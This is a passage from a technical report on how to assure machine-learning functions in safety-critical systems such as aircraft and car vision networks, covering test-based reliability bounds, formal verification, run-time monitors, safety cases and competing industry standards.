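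A bound calculated from fresh test data is simpler and doesn't depend on the network's size. For the sign detector, 26,393 independent images would be enough to show, with 99.9% confidence, that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 of the true one. Such bounds treat simple and complex models alike, which is probably an advantage for an auditor with a fixed error limit, although *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes it as a limitation. Both kinds of bound normally assume that the aircraft will meet the same mix of scenes as the data contain, so neither would cover a winter in Alaska if the images show farmland.

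### Formal verification

A test checks one input, while formal verification proves a property for every input in a region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the most widely studied property, local robustness. A verification tool starts from one correctly classified image and tries to prove that no change smaller than a set amount, such as brightening each pixel by up to 2%, alters the answer. It finds a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) stresses that a failed search for counterexamples is not a proof.

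That paper also shows that, for some networks, any tool that always reaches an answer needs time that grows exponentially with the number of units. Faster tools use approximations and may fail to prove something true. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part in the annual competition for such tools, which had 25 sets of problems. For tools that check the actual program, including its rounding errors, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit at 64 to 512 neurons. *Veriphi* (2026) contrasts academic benchmarks of about 191,000 parameters with production models of more than 100 million, and leaves open whether the methods would work on the larger models.

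The main obstacle is that somebody has to define a correct answer mathematically, and faster tools wouldn't remove it. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that anyone who could do so probably wouldn't need a neural network. No formula identifies the images that contain a glider. A proof about brightness therefore covers every slightly brighter version of one photograph but doesn't apply to other photographs.

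Formal verification suits functions with a few numerical inputs and a clear rule for the output, such as the Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude. Proof and testing can also be combined. The method in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) proves what it can about whole regions of a program's input, samples from the rest, and gives a range for the failure rate with a stated confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a description of the product and its environment, and the description can be wrong.

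### Simulation and data from service

Independent trials take little time in simulation. At one simulated encounter a second, a single computer would finish the 300,000 encounters in the last row of the table in under four days. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) tests learned landing controllers this way, with random starting conditions and disturbances, and warns against judging them by success rate alone. Ten safe landings out of ten and 200 out of 200 are both 100% success rates. But ten landings show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%, while 200 show that it is below 1.5%.

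These figures describe failures in the simulator. If its artificial snow is easier to see through than real snow, more runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. One sensible use of the simulator is to find difficult encounters that can then be staged with real aircraft. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives a related example for road vehicles, in which testers re-enact a rare traffic situation 1,000 times on a track. If there were no failures, the test would support a claim of fewer than 3 failures in 1,000 such situations, which is useful but far from 1 in 100,000.

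Data from service are the most realistic. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, collects three million hours annually. If nothing goes wrong in that time, the data support a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would take the same fleet 1,000 years, and people are exposed to the risk before the evidence is available. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

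Failures of an aircraft detector are also easy to overlook. If the network misses a glider that passes half a mile away, nothing happens and nobody files a report. To find such misses, operators would have to record the video and compare it with radar tracks or have people check it. They could start with the version that only feeds a cockpit display, while pilots still look out, and use the recordings as evidence for the version that steers the aircraft. The count would restart whenever the developers changed the network.

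### Monitors and second channels

None of these methods shows that a large vision network misses fewer than one aircraft in 100,000. Engineers can instead design the system so that it doesn't need the network to be that reliable. They can add a run-time monitor, which checks the network's inputs or outputs and triggers a safe fallback if it detects a problem, or a second channel that does the network's job by other means.

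Adding an independent channel reduces the testing needed because the two miss probabilities multiply. The strictest row of the encounter table allows one miss in 100,000. If the network misses one aircraft in 100 and the independent channel misses one in 1,000, both miss the same aircraft once in 100,000 encounters. Testers could support the two figures with about 300 and 3,000 encounters without a miss, instead of 300,000.

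A shared cause of failure undermines this, as it does with two cameras trained on the same images. Suppose one encounter in 2,000 happens with a low sun over snow, and both channels always miss the aircraft in those conditions. Each channel can still meet its own target, but both will miss the same aircraft in about one encounter in 2,000, which is 50 times the permitted rate.

Butler and Finelli give a more extreme case. Three versions of a program each run once a second and fail once in a million runs, and the system fails if at least two versions fail on the same run. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing each version separately can't show which figure is right, and measuring joint failures directly requires the original amount of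 testing.

Independence is also a poor assumption in practice. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A white glider against snow is presumably hard to see with any camera. Delseny and colleagues suggest using different training data, types of model, sensors and computers. Each difference removes only some shared causes of failure, and changing the sensor would probably help most with the glider.

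Monitors that look for unfamiliar images or low confidence can also reject correct detections. When Patel and Jung's detectors still met a 1% limit on wrong detections after moving to a new condition, they did so by rejecting at least 71% of the correct ones. In the aircraft, rejecting a correct detection means missing another aircraft. Lohn adds that recognising unfamiliar input is less useful when no person is available to take over. The monitor's reliability is also hard to measure. To show that it catches 99% of the network's misses, testers need to test it on about 300 misses. If the network misses 1% of aircraft, collecting that many takes about 30,000 encounters.

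A very simple second channel avoids some of the dependence found between two complex programs. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* presents a method for systems in which one channel is complex and the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults. The assessor multiplies the probability that the complex channel fails by the probability that the simple one contains a fault. Whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't vary with the difficulty of the input, so a difficult input can't create that dependence.

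For the steering camera, a short program could block any turn that would take the aircraft below a safe height, and reviewers could check it under DO-178C. This would protect well against the worst effects of a false alarm, but no comparably simple program can detect when the network has missed a glider. If one existed, the designers could have used it instead of the network.

US Air Force guidance leaves this problem to individual programs. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center uses "complex functions" to mean software that relies on learning or adaptive algorithms instead of pre-programmed behaviour. Its 2022 advisory warns that such designs typically don't meet all the airworthiness criteria for safety-critical software, so programs may need "specific architectures". It recommends consulting the center's experts early but doesn't describe a suitable architecture or say how much evidence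 would be enough.

### What a standard could ask at each level of severity

A standard could limit how much reliability anyone may claim for a learned function from testing alone. One failure in 1,000 encounters is a reasonable limit for now, because a large program could stage 3,000 independent encounters but not 300,000. Other parts of the system would have to provide any further reliability required. The rates below are approximate rates for large aircraft.

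| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | What the standard could require |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | A direct test of the whole function, about 3,000 hours or the equivalent number of encounters |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | A direct test in each main operating condition, with recorded data from service to confirm it |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | The same tests, and an independent safeguard if the permitted miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 encounters |
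| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | The same tests, and a safeguard that reviewers can verify without relying on the network's test results |

The draft aviation standard's limit of DAL C is fairly consistent with these figures. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each per year could accumulate the 300,000 hours needed to show that Major failures are rare enough in one year, but would need a century for Hazardous failures, the next row.

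At every level, developers should state what counts as one trial, explain why the trials are independent, and fix the number of trials before testing begins. They should report misses and false alarms separately for each condition. After retraining, they should repeat the test on new flights or justify keeping the old results. How they combine this with their other evidence depends on the form of the standard.

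If an airliner with a steering camera is on a collision course once every 10,000 hours, and the camera's network is credited with missing one aircraft in 1,000, the safeguard would have to catch 99 of every 100 aircraft the network missed. Existing collision-avoidance equipment might do that, but not for gliders that lack the equipment. The standard would therefore have to keep the system out of airspace those gliders use, or require another sensor that can detect them.

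## Prescribed tasks or an argued safety case

The developers of the steering camera could finish with a hazard log, a data specification, the results of 3,000 staged encounters and a rule that keeps the aircraft away from gliding clubs. An assessor then has to use those records to reach a decision. Standards organise that step in three ways.

| Form of standard | What the developer does | What the assessor checks | Example |
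|---|---|---|---|
| List of tasks | Carries out named activities | Whether the developer did each one | The level-of-rigor table in MIL-STD-882E |
| List of objectives | Achieves stated results by any suitable method | Whether the evidence meets each objective | DO-178C, the ARP6983/ED-324 draft |
| Argued case | Explains, with evidence, why the system is acceptably safe | Whether the explanation holds | UL 4600 |

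Many standards mix these forms. ISO 26262 prescribes a development process and also requires a safety case. According to Delseny and colleagues, an independent assessor on European railways must examine the safety case before the authorities consider approval. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) concludes that most system-level standards and frameworks now require a safety case or something similar. Civil aviation and the US military are the main exceptions. Objectives can also be so general that developers have to argue that their system meets them, as with the three properties in the FAA-sponsored study of runway alignment.

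### A short case for the steering camera

A safety case contains claims, which are statements that could turn out to be false, and evidence, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. Engineers often draw the whole thing as a chart in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. This is part of a case for the camera, with invented figures:

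| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The camera is acceptably safe to steer a four-seat aircraft by day, in weather fit for visual flight |
| Argument | The hazard log lists two dangers, a missed aircraft and a turn too close to the ground, and both are rare enough |
| Claim 1 | The camera misses fewer than one collision course per million flight hours |
| Claim 2 | The camera cannot steer the aircraft below a safe height |
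| Argument for claim 1 | Collision courses occur once in 10,000 flight hours, so missing fewer than 1 in 100 is enough |
| Evidence for claim 1 | 300 independent staged encounters without a miss |
| Doubt about claim 1 | Only 12 of the 300 encounters took place over snow |

By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below 1 in 100. Twelve encounters over snow without a miss show only that the miss rate there is below about 22%. The team could stage about 290 more encounters over snow. It could instead exclude snow from the operational design domain, but then it would have to claim, with evidence, that something keeps the aircraft away from snow.

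The argument needs as much checking as the evidence. If collision courses are more common than the team assumed, as they might be near a gliding club, claim 1 is unsupported even though nothing is wrong with the 300 encounters.

### The AMLAS method

Writing a safety case from scratch is hard, and two teams would probably organise the same evidence differently. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) provides ready-made argument patterns for learned components. The method is mainly for models that are trained by supervised learning and then frozen. It has six stages, and at the end of each the team fills in a pattern with its own claims and evidence.

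The team begins by deciding which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. If conventional equipment provides a backup, the component's share of those requirements can be smaller. The team also records what people contribute and whether they might trust the system too much. The pattern explicitly assumes that the component's requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption.

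In stage two, the team translates the requirements into measurable properties of the model. Hawkins and colleagues turn a requirement to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away into limits such as locating each person to within five pixels and detecting anyone present with at least 93% accuracy. The limits should reflect the consequences of each error, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30.

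Stage three covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a program that reads 43 kinds of road sign, at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. The team has to identify the combinations with no data and explain why those gaps don't matter. Labels need similar care. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. The team also collects a separate set of data for verification, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and hides this set from the developers.

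In stage four, the developers train candidate models, compare them on an internal test set, and record why they chose the model type and settings. In stage five, people independent of the developers check every requirement by testing, formal proof or both. In stage six, the team puts the model into the complete system. They predict the model's errors, show that the system can tolerate them, and arrange to monitor whether assumptions such as good light hold. They repeat this stage whenever they deploy an updated model.

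The method is workable. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a learned component that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. But a team can fill in every pattern and still produce a weak safety argument. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' own examples, a detector finds pedestrians in 80% of images, and the system compensates by taking a majority vote over several consecutive images. As with the no-entry signs for taxiing pilots, the vote doesn't help if the detector misses the same pedestrian in every image.

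### What UL 4600 asks for

UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2020) requires an argued safety case for a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. The case must be a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence covering the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety. The standard doesn't impose a development process. For example, the developer must keep a hazard log but can use any reasonable method to find the hazards.

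Most of the first edition's 281 pages are prompts about things a developer might forget. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020), they include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Each prompt is mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and developers can skip those that don't matter for their vehicle. Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor, described the approach as "We're standardizing the safety case."

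Some prompts do specify evidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the draft put to the vote, reports that a developer who claims adequate perception must give at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. The developer must also keep checking the case after release, using safety performance indicators. For the steering camera, an indicator could be the share of aircraft on radar that the camera missed. If it rose above 1 in 100, claim 1 would no longer hold. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often don't state how an indicator contributes to safety.

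The assessment is less demanding than the prompts. An independent assessor must examine the safety case but can be an employee of the developer. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial page by a principal contributor, explains that the assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while the development team judges the technical substance. The public may never learn that an assessment took place. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), calls its own requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

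### The 2025 proposal for the US military

Kapusta and colleagues propose an argued case for the Defense Department's AI systems. Every system would have the same top claim, that it achieves its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, within its defined scope and throughout its life. The developer first breaks this claim into smaller ones and records what evidence each needs and how reviewers will decide whether to accept it. The team then tests the system, fixes problems, checks the fixes and submits the case for review, repeating these steps until the reviewers accept the top claim. After acceptance, the team monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals and after major changes.

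The proposal would save work because a hazard analysis done under MIL-STD-882E could serve as evidence in the same case as a cybersecurity test. But it doesn't set acceptable levels of risk, choose analysis methods or assign responsibilities. Two programs could therefore build the same camera, follow every step and still accept very different miss rates. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs need more detail before they can use the process, and suggest templates and a database of common AI hazards.

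### The case for arguments

Technology can change faster than a committee can revise a list of tasks. SAE and EUROCAE have worked on machine learning since 2019, and the first issue of their standard will cover only frozen, supervised models. Claim 1, by contrast, would make just as much sense for a network trained by a method nobody has invented yet.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate British offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, similarly argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that rule-makers could never have kept up with that industry's technology. Detailed rules suit the US nuclear submarine fleet, which has a few classes of vessel and one operator, but offshore installations differ widely in design and ownership. Learned functions are more like offshore installations.

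The better reason for requiring arguments is that nobody yet knows which tasks make a network safe. No one has shown, for instance, that programs completing Nagy's fourteen tasks have fewer mishaps. Wilkinson observes that anyone who regulates by rules in effect promises that people who follow them will be safe, and that this is as hard to prove as a safety case. An argued case at least makes the developers explain the connection between their tasks and safety. A contractor who had reviewed the network's code, for example, would have to explain how that review shows that the network can find a white glider.

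### Nimrod and the case against

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

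Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the team had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the case, and few there knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also criticized military safety cases more generally, because the people writing them argued that equipment was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be.

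Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson (2014), in *The Next Accident Awaits*, a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it affects reviewers as well as authors. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of it. Leveson thinks that developers who follow a required process avoid the problem because they don't choose what to show the regulator. That goes too far, because a team told to stage 3,000 encounters can still pick clear summer days unless the standard also specifies how to choose them.

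Leveson also doubts that regulators could find enough people to judge individual arguments. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 for 105 installations, but the United States had about 60 for 3,500. A regulator of learned functions would need people who understand both the network and the aircraft, and such people are presumably rarer.

Neither side has good evidence about how safety cases affect accidents. Leveson notes that civil aviation has one of the best safety records without using them, but aviation differs from other industries in many other ways. Wilkinson replies that major accidents are too rare to show the effect of safety cases, and cites a 2003 review for the British regulator that found good support for the view that they improve hazard identification. The review collected perceived benefits, so it is weak evidence that safety cases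 reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped to write AMLAS, reject some objections to safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible one.

### Review, recorded doubts and patterns

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", make them short, and give maintainers and operators a major role in writing them. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for British nuclear inspectors, now has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case.

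Independent review, the usual remedy for bias, did not prevent the failure of the Nimrod safety case, and the inquiry held the independent adviser, QinetiQ, partly responsible. Wilkinson puts more trust in a well-paid regulator that challenges the case rigorously. UL 4600's assessor is in-house and mainly checks that the case is complete, which is much weaker scrutiny.

Recording doubts gives reviewers something specific to look for. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a form for "argument defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. The project held two workshops at which defence officials and outside experts looked for defeaters. A case with no recorded doubts should make an assessor suspicious. People can still overlook doubts, as they can hazards, so recording doubts reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

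Standard patterns such as those in AMLAS make missing parts easier to notice, since an assessor knows where the data claim should be. They can also make a poor case look good. Haddon-Cave had seen Goal Structuring Notation charts yards long, and warned against taking comfort from complexity. Calculating a confidence score for the whole argument doesn't yet solve this problem. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice.

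### How often assessors agree

No published study seems to have given assessors the same complete safety case for a learned function and counted how often they reached the same verdict. The nearest evidence comes from studies of smaller judgements. In *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), two people rated doubts that language models had raised about existing assurance cases. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

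κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers rated how well each doubt explained why there was a problem, and in one set they agreed on 42 of 75 doubts, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so kappa was slightly negative. The other reported kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.44, which is slight to moderate agreement.

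Language models did no better as reviewers. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), several models gave four assurance cases similar overall ratings, but their agreement was below chance on criteria such as how well the argument stood up to criticism. Reviewers can therefore give a case similar overall ratings while differing considerably on what is wrong with it.

People agree more when they answer narrow questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people scored threats to a payment system on 21 factors, and a formula turned the scores into severity bands. Pairs of raters got the same band 92% of the time. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and were within one point on 97%. Most disagreements were about practices that a document described but that had no separate record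 to inspect. Both studies are about security, and neither compares a task list with an argued case, but they suggest that specific questions and required records help assessors agree.

### Which form is most consistent

A list of objectives with fixed definitions is the best way to keep terms consistent. An argued safety case is the weakest way if it lets each manufacturer define "safe", as UL 4600 does.

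A list of tasks is probably the best way to get two analysts to the same result, especially if it prescribes the forms they fill in. But the analysts may agree only that the team did the work, not that the camera is safe.

An argued case is best for comparing evidence between industries, provided all the arguments follow the same pattern. A carmaker and an aircraft manufacturer run different tests, but both can state a permitted miss rate, the number of independent trials, the conditions covered and the remaining doubts. If every company designed its own argument, an assessor would struggle to compare even two cameras.

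A common standard should therefore combine the three. It could fix the terms and objectives, require a few tasks, and require a short safety case that follows a standard pattern and explains why the evidence is enough. Assessors should have to answer narrow questions about each step, such as whether the trials cover every condition named in the claim. Two assessors who may disagree about whether the steering camera's case is compelling can still count the encounters over snow and agree that there are only 12.

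## One common standard or one for each industry

Safety cases that follow a standard pattern are easy to compare across industries only if those industries require similar evidence. Cars and industrial machinery have their own safety standards, and committees in both fields are adding material on machine learning.

### Cars

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adds requirements for AI components in production vehicles. It focuses on machine learning but does not go into particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

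*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The steps are similar to those in AMLAS, which Hawkins helped write. Once a stop sign in the car's path is within 80 metres, the network must detect it in 95% of video frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. The developers turn these requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real and how accurately it locates them. A network could reach 0.90 by drawing very accurate boxes while missing too many signs, so the developers must also justify why that score is high enough to meet each original requirement.

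ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace their data requirements to the safety requirements and to analyse the data set for gaps that could cause harm. Hawkins asks for images of every viable combination of conditions. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 kinds of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, but the data set has only about 52,000 images. Even after the developers remove impossible combinations, many cases will probably have one image or none. The developers make up for a shortage of heavy rain with artificial images, which help only if the network responds to artificial rain as it does to real rain.

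ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a form ISO uses to publish material before a full international standard is ready. ISO decided in February 2026 to revise it, and on 7 October registered two parts of a full standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms, and *Part 2* will contain requirements for any AI technology or application in a vehicle. Later parts will cover particular methods, including machine learning. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Geely Auto secures AI safety certification under ISO/PAS 8800 from SGS-TÜV Saar* reports that a private certifier has already given the Chinese carmaker the first certificate for following the ISO/PAS 8800 process. The certificate covers Geely's processes, not the safety of a particular car.

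CRI's *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) reported on 8 September that China's standards administration had approved the start of a separate international standard on AI safety in cars. Experts from China and the United States lead the project jointly, with colleagues from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. Li Bo, of China's automotive standards institute, wants the standard to turn general principles into measurable limits. The main limit Li gives is a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which developers would divide among the AI subsystems. CRI doesn't name the international body responsible or give a document number. ISO began a report on metrics for vehicle AI safety in June, but no public document connects the two projects.

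A numerical limit is useful, but this one means little until somebody defines "incident". A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, could have ten incidents daily and stay within the limit. That might be tolerable if an incident is an unnecessary stop, but not if it is a death. The limit falls between aviation's approximate limits for Minor and Major failures.

Dividing the limit also makes it harder to test. If any of five subsystems can cause an incident, each gets a share of one incident per 50,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing that a subsystem stays within its share takes about 150,000 hours without a failure. A large fleet could log those hours in a few days, provided the software didn't change.

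### Industrial control

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that protect people from machinery and industrial processes. Its current edition dates from 2010. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, gives guidance on using AI in such systems. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional-safety standards don't deal with AI, and some forbid it.

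TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. No known set of methods is sufficient for class III. One product can contain more than one class. For example, the C++ code that runs a neural network can be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

The report also classifies AI by how a system uses it. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At level B, developers use it only to build that system. At level C, it affects safety indirectly, and at level D, it is separated well enough that it cannot affect safety. Only at level D may a model continue learning in service. The draft aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324, similarly accepts only models that do not change in service.

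This scheme would help an engineer decide where to begin, but it may not give consistent results. One analyst could put the stop-sign detector in class II because extra tests seem sufficient, while another could put it in class III because nobody has shown that they are. Only the first analyst could then use the detector in a safety function.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will rely on these classes. A draft of its first part, on the website of the British standards body BSI, covers class I, and class II if developers also follow ISO/IEC TS 22440. TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469 and turns its guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, describes TS 22440 as a companion to the functional-safety standard that already applies to a product.

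The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition, and voting on the edition's second part closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC. TS 22440 seems to be further behind. Its part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. The new edition might therefore refer developers of class II systems to a document that is not yet final.

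### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems in many industries, and European standards bodies are writing standards that companies can follow to show they comply. Because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, these standards have to cover biased hiring programs as well as dangerous machines. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 in some cases and 2 August 2028 in others. The delay gives the standards bodies more time but leaves companies without settled rules for longer.

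One general standard, ISO/IEC 5259-4 on data quality, may already have some influence. In November, a Chinese standards official announced that EU bodies had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing compliance (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). China led the writing of the standard, so the official has an interest in stressing its reach. A technical reference is also weaker than a standard that the law recognises as a way to comply.

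### The documents compared

| Document | Scope | Kinds of learning | Risk scale | Data requirements | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in car electronics | No specific provision | ASIL A to D | None for training data | Required process and safety case |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functional insufficiencies in cars | No fixed limit; an annex discusses machine learning | No grades of its own | Advice in the annex | Analysis and tests showing that the remaining risk is reasonable |
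| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in production road vehicles | Mainly machine learning, with re-approval after retraining | Targets from the vehicle's safety analysis | Requirements traced to safety, and a safety analysis of the data | Assurance argument, tests and monitoring in service |
| Chinese-led project (2026) | AI in connected and self-driving cars | Not announced | At most one incident per 10,000 hours | Planned | Safety analysis, tests and monitoring |
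| IEC 61508 (2010) | Electronic safety systems in many industries | No specific provision | SIL 1 to 4 | None for training data | Required process and techniques |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI in or around such systems | Before service only, except at level D | Classes and usage levels, but no scale of harm | Advice on preparing data and detecting changes | Tests and safeguards chosen case by case |
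| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Learning in service allowed, with safeguards | High-risk or not | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Technical documentation and an assessment of conformity |

ISO/PAS 8800 has the most developed data requirements of the safety standards in the table. IEC 61508 has the widest industrial scope but does not cover training data. Their risk scales measure different things; otherwise, combining the two standards would be fairly simple.

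### One network with four grades

Suppose a supplier sells the same sign-reading network for city cars, factory trucks, army trucks and taxiing airliners. In each, failing to stop at a sign could kill someone.

Under ISO 26262, an analyst rates the severity of the harm from S1 to S3, exposure to the situation from E1 to E4, and controllability from C1 to C3, where C3 means people could rarely prevent the harm. Adding the three numbers gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A, while a lower total needs only ordinary quality management. A driverless car that can't read stop signs in a city scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D. If an attentive driver would stop in time in 95% of cases, controllability improves to C2 and the grade falls to ASIL C.

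IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs), which are ranges of permitted failure rates. For a function in frequent use, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Suppose the factory truck runs 5,000 hours a year, one missed sign in 100 kills somebody, and the company accepts one death in 10,000 years of operation. That is one death in 50 million hours, so the network may miss one sign in 500,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This rate is in the SIL 1 range, so the function needs SIL 1. If the company accepted only one death in 100,000 years, the function would need SIL 2.

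MIL-STD-882E uses the software criticality index, and DO-178C uses the DAL. This table includes the levels that Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel suggested for their runway-sign reader. For the factory truck, the table is based on the assumption that an attentive person would catch nine out of ten missed signs.

| Vehicle | Standard | With an attentive person | With nobody watching | Strictest grade on the scale |
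|---|---|---|---|---|
| City car | ISO 26262 | ASIL C | ASIL D | ASIL D |
| Factory truck | IEC 61508 | No SIL | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
| Army truck | MIL-STD-882E | Index 3 | Index 1 | Index 1 |
| Airliner | DO-178C | DAL D | DAL B or A | DAL A |

Even the labels are confusing. Level D is the strictest level for cars, but for aircraft it is the least strict level that requires any work. A criticality index of 1 requires the most work, while SIL 1 requires the least. Renaming the grades wouldn't make them equivalent, because they are based on different factors. Exposure counts towards an ASIL but not towards the criticality index, and a SIL depends on how much risk somebody has decided to accept.

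The ASIL in this example also applies only to faults, such as a computer error that makes the network miss the sign. If the network misses the sign because the training images contained too little fog, ISO 21448 applies, which has no letter grades. A supplier who advertised the network as "ASIL D" would tell the other three customers very little about how often it misses signs.

### The argument for sharing data and training checks

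The argument for a common standard is that models and data fail in similar ways in every industry, and that the same suppliers serve many industries. If both are true, one industry should be able to use another's checks of data and training.

Good evidence supports the premise that machine learning fails in similar ways across industries. The stop-sign developers had too few images of heavy rain, and the drone-detection team had too many images with the drone in the middle. The US Navy's researchers listed missing scenarios and wrong labels. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists much the same risks for machinery.

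However, the same failure can matter much more in one industry than in another. A lack of foggy images is dangerous for the car but irrelevant for a truck that never leaves a warehouse. Severity also differs, since missing a sign at walking speed may cause only a bruise.

Developers need more evidence when their system meets a situation more often, even if the accepted risk is the same. Suppose the city car and the army truck are each allowed to miss one stop sign per 100,000 miles. The car passes 500 signs every 1,000 miles, so it can miss one in 50,000. The truck drives mostly across open country and passes five, so it can miss one in 500. By the rule of three, the car's developers need about 150,000 independent encounters without a miss, while the army's need about 1,500. The army's test results would be far too weak for the carmaker, even if every image and label were excellent.

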